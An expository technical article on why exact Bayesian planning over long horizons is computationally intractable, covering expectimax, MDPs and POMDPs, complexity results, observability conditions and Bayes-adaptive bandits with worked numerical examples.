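# Exact Bayesian planning over long horizons: why it is intractable, and how to model the computation an agent can afford

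## Planning as a choice among policies

A Bayesian agent holds probabilities about the world, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and acts to maximize its expected reward. In exact Bayesian planning, the ideal form of this, the agent compares all complete plans before its first move and chooses the one that does best under its own beliefs. A complete plan specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might meet. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research, control theory and economics use this ideal both as a definition of good decision-making and as a target for practical methods. Exact planning is feasible only for small problems, because the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

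### One machine, one test

A workshop manager has one job to run on a second-hand machine. She believes the machine is sound with probability 0.7 and otherwise faulty. Running the job earns 10 if the machine is sound, but ruins the material and loses 20 if it is faulty. She can run the job, walk away with nothing, or pay 1 to test the machine before deciding. A sound machine passes the test with probability 0.9, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. She has time for at most one test.

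If she runs the job at once she can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly better than walking away.

If she tests first, the chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Sound machines account for 0.63 of that, so after a pass the probability that the machine is sound is 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. Running the job is then worth about 7.4. After a fail, the probability drops to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23. Running the job would lose about 13 on average, so she should not run it. Testing first and acting on the result is therefore worth 0.69 × 7.4 − 1, or about 4.1, so she should test.

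She had six complete plans to choose from:

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Run the job now | 1.0 |
| Walk away now | 0.0 |
| Test; run on a pass, walk away on a fail | 4.1 |
| Test; run whatever the result | 0.0 |
| Test; walk away whatever the result | −1.0 |
| Test; walk away on a pass, run on a fail | −5.1 |

In the general theory, testing, running the job and walking away are *actions*, and a pass or a fail is an *observation*. The *history* is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. It is empty at the start, and after a test it is "test, pass" or "test, fail". The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps over which reward counts, here two. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) defines a *policy* as a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it could meet. Each row of the table is a policy. A policy's expected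 reward is the average of its total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Her 0.7 is a *prior*, the probability she holds before seeing the evidence, and the 0.91 and 0.23 are *posteriors*, that probability updated on the evidence. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a general setting in which the agent starts with a class of possible environments. Each environment specifies how likely every observation is after every history and action, and each has a prior weight. The manager's class has two environments, one with a sound machine and one with a faulty machine. The agent predicts by averaging the environments' probabilities using their current weights. It learns by multiplying each weight by the probability that environment gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The *Bayes-optimal policy*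 has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior.

### Working backwards

We can find the best row without writing out the table by working backward from the last decision. After a pass, running is worth 7.4 and walking away is worth 0, so the best choice is to run. After a fail, running is worth −13, so the best choice is to walk away, for 0. Averaging 7.4 and 0 by the probabilities of a pass and a fail, then subtracting the price of the test, gives testing a value of 4.1. Testing is therefore the best first move, since running without a test is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0.

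This procedure is *expectimax*: maximise where the agent moves, average where the environment moves. Write V for the best achievable expected reward from a history h with m steps left, and let x stand for whatever the agent receives after action a, its reward r included. Then

Vₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₓ P(x | h, a) · [ r + Vₘ₋₁(hax) ]

where hax is the old history with the new action and its result added, and V₀ is zero. P is the agent's own prediction, averaged over all the environments it considers possible, so each step of the recursion takes account of what the agent would have learned by then. That is why the formula can recommend paying for a test: the 4.1 already includes the change of mind that a fail would bring about.

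Hutter points out in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the maximising and averaging have to alternate in the order in which things happen. In the machine example, if the manager had to choose her whole sequence of actions in advance, with all the maximising done before any averaging, the test would be useless to her and she could expect at most 1. If she could see the machine's condition before choosing anything, with all the averaging done first, she could expect 7. Her real position is between these two, and only the alternating calculation gives the correct value of 4.1.

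Expectimax visits each history once, whereas the table lists every combination of responses to those histories. This considerably reduces the work, since allowing a second test would already expand the table from six rows to 38. But the number of histories also grows quickly. Veness and colleagues give the computation required by the naive calculation as the number of action–percept pairs raised to the power m, which makes it feasible only for tiny values of m.

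### When the agent can see the state

Much of the history is often irrelevant. A chess player needs the position on the board and very little about how it arose. The *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of this favourable case. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The agent knows all of these numbers and always sees which state it is in. The next state depends on the present state and action alone (the Markov property), so an optimal policy needs only the current state and the number of steps left. Expectimax then shrinks to the *Bellman recursion*:

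Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state, and γ can be treated as 1 for now. The best value with t steps left comes from choosing the action that maximizes the reward now plus the average best value with t − 1 steps left. A computer fills in a table of these values for one step left, uses it to fill in the table for two, and continues up to T.

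Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with mail to deliver and a coffee request to meet. At every step the robot earns 1 if no mail is waiting and 3 if nobody is waiting for coffee. Fetching either item and delivering mail always succeed, but delivering coffee succeeds with probability 0.3. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, because a certain 1 is better than a 0.3 chance of 3. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, because it would then have two attempts to deliver it. Success on the first attempt earns 3 on both remaining steps, so the expected reward is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, against 2 for the mail. Planning one step further ahead changes the best first action, so an agent that plans over a shorter horizon to save effort may choose the wrong action immediately, as well as later on.

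Some tasks have no natural last step, so their total reward may be infinite. The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The discount can represent impatience or a probability of 1 − γ at each step that the task ends. Discounting also restores an approximate horizon. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total.

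### When the agent cannot see the state

The manager never sees whether her machine is sound, only a test result that depends on it. Her problem is a small *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP differs from an MDP only in that the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The agent still knows the dynamics, and the probability of each observation depends on the state and the last action.

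Many different states can look the same here, so acting on the latest observation alone would be a poor policy. The agent needs its *belief state*, the probability distribution over what it does not know, given its history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot at either end stays put if the wall blocks it. At first the robot is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If the robot had been on square 2, the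 second move would probably have taken it to the goal, so it is probably on square 4.

A correctly updated belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. We can therefore turn any POMDP into an MDP by treating the belief state as the state, and the Bellman recursion applies as before. However, the new MDP has a continuum of states, even if the original problem had only four.

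Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example illustrates optimal behaviour over beliefs. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the agent believes this with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two such reports, the probability is 0.97 and the expected reward is about 6.7. The optimal policy over a long run is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other, and then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead rises to five.

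In both examples, the agent knows the rules and is uncertain only about the state. An agent that is also uncertain about the rules can form beliefs about them in the same way, which gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

### Slow problems and impossible ones

Calling a planning problem *intractable* is a claim about how fast the computation needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a method that needs n² steps on an input of length n finishes instantly at both n = 50 and n = 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 13 days at n = 50 and about 40 trillion years at n = 100. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast adds only about ten to the largest n the second method can handle in the same time.

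Complexity theorists distinguish polynomial growth (n², n³ and so on) from anything faster, and they measure a problem by its worst case, which is how the best possible algorithm performs on the hardest input of each length. *P* is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not one can find it that fast. *Computational Complexity* (Mole, 2025) gives the example of a jigsaw, which is hard to assemble but easy to check. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning over a fixed horizon might belong in PSPACE because, although the tree of histories is enormous, a program running expectimax can explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory.

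A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that MDPs are in P and that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists it as unproven that any of these classes is larger than the one before. So although nearly everyone in the field believes that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, nobody has proved it.

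Whether planning takes polynomial time also depends on how the problem is written down. MDPs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but thirty yes-or-no features are enough to produce a billion states. Worst cases may be rare, too. Mole notes that certain questions about Tetris are hard in the worst case because someone can translate hard logic puzzles into sequences of blocks. We can infer very little from this about the random sequences that players actually get.

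No algorithm solves every instance of an *undecidable* problem, however long it runs. Boutilier and colleagues cite a planning example from Madani, Condon and Hanks. The problem is to decide whether any plan reaches the goal with at least a certain probability, when actions are uncertain, the agent observes nothing and plans can be any length. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find such a plan if one exists. Otherwise, it may search forever without establishing that there is none.

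A finite horizon removes this difficulty. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many policies, and Hutter says that finding the optimal action poses no problem in principle if the environment is known and computable. Discounting nearly removes the difficulty too, because a planner can ignore everything after a distant enough step and still get an answer as accurate as it needs. Near-optimal discounted planning in a POMDP is therefore decidable, contrary to what Boutilier and colleagues state, though this argument does not extend to finding the exact optimum. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI plans under a prior over all computable environments, and even with a finite horizon no program can compute its choices exactly, though a program can approximate them ever more closely.

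The main obstacle to exact planning is therefore time. An algorithm exists and is easy to write down, but no agent could wait for it to finish. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues at length against the idea that once we know something is computable, the resources needed to compute it are of little philosophical interest. For planning, we need to establish how much computation the exact solution requires and whether any cleverer method could avoid needing that much. We also need to decide how a theory of agents should represent this requirement, since the definition of the Bayes-optimal policy contains no term for it.

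## Why exact planning fails when the state is hidden

Take an agent with A actions, O possible observations and a horizon of T steps. If it fixed its actions in advance and ignored what it saw, it would have A^T sequences to choose from. A policy is a far bigger object, because it needs an action ready for every run of observations: one for the first step, O for the second, O² for the third and so on. (The agent's own past actions add nothing to this count, since the policy already fixes them.) These decisions add up to (O^T − 1)/(O − 1), with A options in each, so the number of deterministic policies is

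A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1))

The number of full histories, in which both actions and observations vary, is only (AO)^T. With two actions and two observations the figures are:

| Horizon T | Fixed action sequences | Full histories | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Going from five steps to ten squares the number of histories. It raises the number of policies to the 33rd power.

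### Why a large number proves nothing

Nobody can search through 10³⁰⁷ policies, but a problem with even more policies can be easy to solve exactly. In an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, a policy picks one of four actions for each state at each step. That is 5,000 choices, so there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The Bellman recursion finds the best of them in 50 × 100 × 4 × 100 = 2 million operations, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

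Part of the saving comes from making the choices one at a time, as expectimax does. This part remains when the state is hidden. On the ten-step problem, expectimax considers about a million histories instead of 10³⁰⁷ policies.

The rest of the saving comes from merging. Fifty steps with 4 actions and 100 states can unfold in 400⁵⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, ways. All of them pass through the same 100 states, and the best continuation from a given state at step 30 is the same however the agent got there. One entry in the table serves every route. (The entries for one step still have to wait for those of the step after it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that MDPs are complete for P, so a large bank of parallel processors would probably not shorten the work much.)

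When the state is hidden, the planner can no longer merge histories that end in the same state. Different histories usually leave the agent with different beliefs, which may call for different actions, so each history needs its own entry in the plan. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) puts the computation for the exact recursion at (OA)^T, where O is the number of observations, A the number of actions and T the horizon. Researchers call this exponential growth the *curse of history*.

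Rounding every belief to a point on a grid merges histories whose beliefs are nearly equal, but it makes the running time exponential in the number of states instead of the horizon. This is the *curse of dimensionality*. For 100 states, the grid has about 4 × 10¹³ points if every probability is a multiple of one tenth, and about 2.5 × 10²² if every probability is a multiple of one twentieth.

So the two obvious methods are both exponential. Someone could still find a third method that isn't, and ruling that out requires a different kind of proof.

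### A logic puzzle disguised as a planning problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis supplied the proof in 1987. They showed how to turn any *quantified Boolean formula* into a POMDP, so that anyone who could plan exactly could also decide whether the formula is true. Such a formula is a statement about true-or-false variables that alternates between "there is" and "for every". For example:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x or y), (y or z), and (not-y or not-z) are all true.

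The three brackets are *clauses*, and all of them must hold. This formula is true because setting x to true and then giving z the opposite value to y satisfies every clause. The alternation works like a short game in which one side needs a move that leaves it an answer to every reply. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In the POMDP, the environment first draws one of the three clauses at random, without showing the agent which. It then goes through the variables in order. At a "there is" variable, the agent chooses the value by taking one of two actions. At a "for every" variable, the environment sets the value by tossing a coin, and the agent sees the result. The hidden state records the drawn clause, the variable reached and whether the clause holds yet. The agent gets a reward of −1 if the clause still fails at the end, and 0 otherwise.

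An agent that makes x true and z the opposite of y satisfies every clause under either result of the coin, so its expected reward is 0. If the agent must instead choose z before it sees y, the formula becomes false. Whichever value the agent gives z, some clause fails for one result of the coin, so the agent loses at least 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 on average. In general, a policy with an expected reward of 0 exists exactly when the formula is true.

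This construction works only because the clause is hidden from the agent. An agent that knew which clause the environment had drawn could make z true for the second and false for the third, and would never lose, even in the swapped version where the formula is false. Because it does not know, it has to choose values that satisfy all the clauses at once, as the formula requires.

The translation also keeps the POMDP small, because the state has to record only whether one clause holds, not the values chosen so far. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a POMDP with roughly 80,000 states, although its variables can take 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values. A polynomial-time method for exact planning would therefore decide every quantified formula in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in PSPACE. Expectimax can run in polynomial memory over such a horizon, so the planning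 problem is also in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

If the formula has only "there is" variables, the agent observes nothing until the end. The same construction then shows that planning without observations is NP-complete. This is easier in theory than planning with observations, because the policy is a list of actions that someone can write down and check.

### Planning in advance does not help

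Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that working out the optimal policy in advance most likely doesn't solve the problem either. Even with unlimited time to prepare, a manufacturer probably couldn't build a small controller that produces each optimal action quickly.

Some POMDPs probably have no optimal controller that is both short to describe and quick to run. Any formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every" can be turned into a POMDP. If every POMDP had such a controller, the formula would be true exactly when there is a short controller such that, for every sequence of coin tosses and every clause, the controller's choices satisfy the clause. All formulas, however deeply nested, would then reduce to formulas with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

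Golowich and colleagues extend the result to policies that are close to optimal. Unless a similar collapse happens among larger complexity classes, some POMDPs have no good policy with a description of manageable length. Part of the difficulty is therefore the size of the policy itself, and an agent given the optimal policy might not have enough memory to store it.

### Problems without a last step

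With a finite horizon, the agent could in principle finish planning. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that planning is undecidable for a broad class of problems in which the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. For these problems, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy beats a given threshold. This holds for discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward per step and the probability of avoiding a bad state. Section 1's planning problem, with no observations and plans of any length, is one case of this result.

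Questions about a POMDP can be undecidable even when it has only a handful of states, because the agent's belief is a list of real numbers, whose unlimited digits can store an unlimited amount of information.

The exact problem is undecidable for discounted, undiscounted and average reward, but approximation is undecidable only for the last two. A designer who accepts discounting and a small error can therefore set the undecidability aside. The PSPACE result is harder to avoid, because it applies to horizons no longer than the problem's description.

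### Settling for less

The 1987 construction does not settle whether tolerating a small error makes planning tractable. Suppose that the formula has 400 clauses and 50 coin-tossed variables, and that a policy fails on one clause under one sequence of tosses. Its average loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to matter to any sensible agent. Golowich and colleagues make the general point that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem covers only exponentially small errors.

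In the version without observations, repetition widens the gap between true and false formulas. If the formula has m clauses, the agent plays 5m rounds, each with a freshly drawn clause, and gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every round. If the formula is true, the agent can guarantee the reward. If it is false, any choice of values fails at least one of the m clauses, so the chance of passing every round is at most (1 − 1/m)^(5m), which is below 1 per cent. A planner with an error of 0.4 could still tell the two cases apart, so finding a plan with that error is NP-hard.

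When the agent receives observations, the argument is harder but the conclusion is stronger. Golowich and colleagues cite papers, including one by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), showing that planning to within a fixed amount of the optimum is PSPACE-hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk also cover relative error, where the planner must reach only a fixed percentage of the best possible reward. Approximation alone therefore doesn't make planning tractable in the worst case.

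Another concession is to look only for policies that fit in limited space. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk justify this in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* by noting that knowing an effective plan exists is of little use if the plan is too long to write down. Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows how hard the restricted problem is for POMDPs. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program with coin tosses answers correctly more than half the time, by however slim a margin. The calculation is hard because the expected reward is a sum over all the histories the policy may respond to, and there can be exponentially many. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and then checking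 it with a PP computation, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Restricting the search to small policies probably makes planning easier, but does not bring it near polynomial time.

The most drastic restriction is to let the agent act on its latest observation alone. Checking such a policy is easy, but finding the best one is NP-hard, and even the best one may perform very poorly. In the tiger problem, opening a door after a single report has an expected reward of −6.5. An agent that forgets all earlier reports can therefore do no better than listen forever, for a reward of −1 a step.

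These finite-horizon bounds all rest on the unproved belief that NP or PSPACE is larger than P. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, shows that planning for two cooperating agents with separate observations is hard for nondeterministic exponential time. That problem is therefore provably outside P, without any such assumption.

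### When observations carry enough information

The main reply to these hardness results is that worst cases may be rare. Moitra notes in *Algorithmic Aspects of Reinforcement Learning I* that the observations in the hard instances carry no information about the state. This is true of the formula construction, where the agent sees only coin tosses that reveal nothing about the clause. A robot's camera or a patient's blood test does give some information about the state.

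Golowich and colleagues turn the remark into a condition. Take any two beliefs b and b′ about the state, and work out what each predicts for the next observation. The POMDP is *γ-observable* if the predictions always differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

Σₒ |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

A report on the tiger that is right 85 per cent of the time gives γ = 0.7. γ falls to 0.3 at 65 per cent accuracy and to 0 at 50 per cent, where the report is no better than a coin toss. The condition has to hold at every step, but it does not restrict how the state changes.

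Under this condition they give an algorithm that comes within ε of the optimal reward in time

T · (OA)^(C · log(ST/ε) / γ⁴)

where S is the number of states and C is a constant. The horizon has moved from the exponent into a logarithm in the exponent. Growth of this sort, like n^(log n), is *quasi-polynomial*. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

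The algorithm works because informative observations make old beliefs irrelevant. Suppose two people are listening for the tiger, one initially 90 per cent sure that it is on the left and the other 90 per cent sure that it is on the right. Once they have heard two more reports of "left" than of "right", the first puts the probability of "left" at 0.997 and the second at 0.78. When the lead reaches four, they are at 0.9999 and 0.991. Their starting beliefs now hardly matter, and neither would any earlier evidence behind those beliefs.

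The general proof follows the distance between two such beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the agent acts, both beliefs pass through the same transition probabilities, which cannot push them further apart. When an observation arrives, the expected divergence drops by exactly the divergence between the two predictions:

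expected KL(new b, new b′) = KL(b, b′) − KL(prediction from b, prediction from b′)

Observability guarantees that the amount subtracted is positive as long as the beliefs differ, so the divergence falls in expectation, though an unlucky observation can increase it. This argument alone is too weak because the expected drop shrinks faster than the remaining distance as the beliefs approach each other, so the agent would have to remember more history than the whole horizon contains. Golowich and colleagues solve this by considering how much the divergence varies from one observation to the next. Either it varies a lot or the drop is larger than the simple bound, and in both cases a suitably chosen measure of distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The agent then needs only a window of recent history whose length grows with the logarithm of T.

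Moitra's *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?* describes the result of keeping only recent actions and observations as an ordinary MDP whose states are short histories. Each step adds the newest action and observation and drops the oldest. Long histories that agree on their recent part merge into one table entry, so backward induction works again.

### How far the reply reaches

The reply has limits, some of which Golowich and colleagues prove. If Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time, as most researchers assume, planning cannot be done in polynomial time even for a fixed γ. Moitra adds that this holds even when the agent sees the true state with some fixed probability at every step.

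Near-optimal planning can still take exponential time when any two states differ in the readings they may produce. Suppose the state consists of two bits, and the sensor shows one of them, picked at random, along with its position. Any two states then differ in what the sensor may show. But an agent that believes only that the bits are equal makes the same predictions about the next reading as an agent that believes only that they are unequal.

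The constants are enormous, too. With γ = 1/2, the proof guarantees that the distance between beliefs shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2⁻⁴⁴ per step. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this guarantee requires a window of more than 10¹⁴ steps. The tiger figures suggest that actual forgetting is much faster, and Moitra lists the true rate as an open problem. As it stands, the theorem describes how the required computation grows but doesn't provide a practical planning method.

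Perhaps the most serious restriction is that observability requires at least as many possible observations as states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) relax it in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. They call a POMDP *ρ-decodable* if some rule guesses the state from a single observation correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Every observable POMDP is decodable, but some decodable POMDPs are not observable. A designer can compute the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

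The algorithm does not depend on forgetting. If the agent guesses the state at every step, at least one of its recent guesses is almost certainly right. If it knew which guess was right, it could discard everything earlier and work forward from that step. Since it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each of the last L steps that the most recent correct guess was made at that step. L grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and a grid over these L probabilities is much smaller than a grid over all the states.

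The gain is limited because each observation can prompt only one guess (or a spread of guesses whose probabilities add up to one), so ρ can never exceed the number of observations divided by the number of states. An agent with a billion hidden states and ten possible readings has a ρ of at most one in a hundred million, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee is also too weak to help with small problems. With two states, two actions, two observations, ρ = 1/2, 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, the proof's bound on the size of the planner's table is about 10²⁵⁰ entries, even with its unspecified constant set to 1, while the full tree of histories has about 10⁶⁰. At 1,000 steps the bound is smaller than the tree, at about 10⁴⁷⁶ compared with 10⁶⁰², but both are far too large for an agent to use.

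Exact planning gets no relief at all from informative observations of this kind. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, map the cost of exact planning over a finite horizon for several kinds of observation:

| What the agent sees at each step | Exact planning |
|---|---|
| The state | in P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| The state with some probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
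| The state with some probability, otherwise an ambiguous signal | PSPACE-complete |
| Ambiguous signals, but neither actions nor sensors have random effects | NP-complete |

The problem in the third row is easier than the one in the fourth because an agent that sees either everything or nothing needs to remember only the last state it saw, when it saw it, and what it has done since, so its policy is short enough to guess and check.

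For the fourth row, Bovy and colleagues reuse the quantified formulas but let the agent see the true state with probability 1/2 at each step. The agent still has a small chance of never seeing the state, and a policy must be perfect even in that case to have an expected reward of exactly 0. The formula is therefore as hard to decide as before. Yet the same POMDP is decodable with ρ = 1/2, and Dobson and colleagues can plan for it near-optimally in quasi-polynomial time. The two results are compatible because the chance of seeing nothing for T steps is 2^−T, so an agent that makes mistakes only in that case loses almost no expected reward. In problems like this one, nearly all the computation in exact planning is for cases that almost never happen.

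That is a strong argument for giving up exactness, at least for agents with good sensors. Golowich and colleagues observe that designers can often improve an agent's sensors but usually can't control the dynamics of its environment. However, *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) cites a theorem of Konsta and colleagues that when a designer can let the agent distinguish only a limited number of states, no algorithm can always decide whether some choice of observations keeps the expected cost of reaching a goal below a threshold. A designer who knows the probability of every reading in every state can still add sensors one at a time and compute ρ after each addition in polynomial time.

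## Why exact planning fails when the environment is unknown

The planners in the last section knew how their environment worked and were unsure only of its current state. Most agents also have to find out what their actions do. A doctor with a new drug does not know how often it works, so each prescription both treats a patient and tests the drug. An agent with a limited number of steps has to divide them between acting on its present beliefs (*exploitation*) and acting to improve them (*exploration*).

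Exact Bayesian planning makes this division without a special rule. The standard model is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, the subject of Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002). Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* credits the idea to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Suppose the agent always sees the state s but does not know a parameter θ that fixes the transition probabilities. Its belief b gives a probability to each value of θ. The pair (s, b) is a *hyperstate*. When the agent takes action a, the chance that it lands in s′ is an average over the environments it considers possible:

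P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ)

Bayes' rule then fixes the new belief b′ exactly. As with belief states in a POMDP, the hyperstates form an MDP with known dynamics, and the Bellman recursion applies:

Vₜ(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′, b′) ]

The b′ on the right lets the recursion count the value of information, as expectimax did for the manager's test.

In simple cases, the agent can represent its belief with a few counts. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent initially treats every probability as equally likely. After w wins and l losses, its belief depends only on w and l, and the chance of a win on the next pull is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2).

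An agent has two pulls and can choose between this machine and another that is known to pay with probability 0.55. Pulling the known machine twice is worth 1.10. The first pull of the unknown machine is worth only 0.5, but the agent can use the result to choose its second pull. After a win, the probability that the unknown machine pays rises to 2/3 and the agent stays with it, while after a loss the probability falls to 1/3 and the agent switches. Starting with the unknown machine is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108, so the agent should try it first.

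An agent that treated its current averages as the true probabilities when planning would pull the known machine twice and learn nothing. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning that an agent planning this way may never gather the evidence it needs to recognise a good policy that looked bad at the start.

### What remembering is worth

The gain is tiny with two pulls, but it can be very large in other problems. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a binary tree, as part of its argument for why language models benefit from backtracking in their reasoning. The tree has depth d and 2^d leaves, one of which, chosen uniformly at random, carries a reward of 1. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each node, and can return to the root from any leaf. The task ends when it finds the reward.

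An agent whose deterministic policy depends only on the current node takes the same path on every trip, so it finds the reward with probability 1/2^d. An agent that remembers which leaves were empty tries the others in turn and always finds it. For d = 10, the expected rewards are about 0.001 and 1.

The comparison overstates the advantage of memory in two ways. First, the adaptive policy needs about 5,600 steps on average for d = 10, so a discount or a short horizon would remove most of its advantage. Second, the exponential gap holds only against deterministic memoryless policies, although Zhang and colleagues state the bound for all memoryless policies. A memoryless policy that tosses a coin at each node picks a new random leaf on each trip. It succeeds 63 per cent of the time when given 1,024 trips, and with no limit on trips it always succeeds eventually, taking about twice as long as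 the adaptive policy.

### The cost of keeping count

The tree is easy to plan for because every order of search is equally good. Slot machines give a better picture of the usual cost. With k machines the agent keeps 2k counts, a number of wins and a number of losses for each. After T pulls the counts add up to T, so the number of possible tallies is the number of ways to divide T among 2k places, which is C(T + 2k − 1, 2k − 1). For T = 100:

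| Machines | Possible histories | Possible belief states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4 × 10¹² |
| 10 | about 10¹³⁰ | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Merging histories with the same counts greatly reduces the computation, enough for a laptop to solve the problem exactly with two machines. But with ten machines, a computer that handled a billion belief states a second would still need more than 150,000 years for the last step alone.

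Duff and Barto say that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon, and Asmuth and Littman likewise describe a belief-space MDP that grows exponentially with the history the agent retains. This is true of the tree of histories, but for a fixed number of machines k, the number of distinct tallies grows only polynomially with the horizon T, as T^(2k−1). It grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, and even an unknown MDP with only 10 states and 4 actions needs 400 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

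### Solving one machine at a time

In the slot-machine problem, the agent can avoid the joint tally if pulls go on forever and it discounts later rewards by γ. John Gittins found that each machine then has a number, its *Gittins index*, which depends only on that machine's own counts, and that always pulling the machine with the highest index is optimal.

The index is the best rate of reward the machine can offer to someone who may stop whenever they like:

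index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

When γ = 0.9, the rule "stop at the first loss" gives a rate of about 0.68 on an untried machine, and the best rule gives about 0.70. The agent should therefore prefer this machine, whose average is 0.5, to one known to pay with probability 0.65. The difference between 0.70 and 0.5 is the value of the chance to learn.

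The saving is large. A machine pulled at most 100 times has 5,151 possible pairs of counts, and all ten machines can share one table of 5,151 indices if they start with the same prior.

This works because a machine doesn't change while the agent leaves it alone. Postponing a machine only delays its rewards, so the agent can compare machines by their rates and start with the best. Duff and Barto list three requirements: the machines are statistically independent, only the chosen machine changes or gives a reward, and the goal is to maximize expected discounted reward.

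Each requirement can easily fail. If the agent knows that one of two machines is good and the other bad, a pull on either is evidence about both. If a machine wears out or recovers while unused, its rewards depend on how long the agent has left it alone. A penalty for switching makes a machine's value depend on which one the agent used last. Even a fixed number of pulls invalidates the result, because every pull brings the end nearer for all the machines. The index therefore solves the endless discounted problem, but not the 100-pull problem counted in the table.

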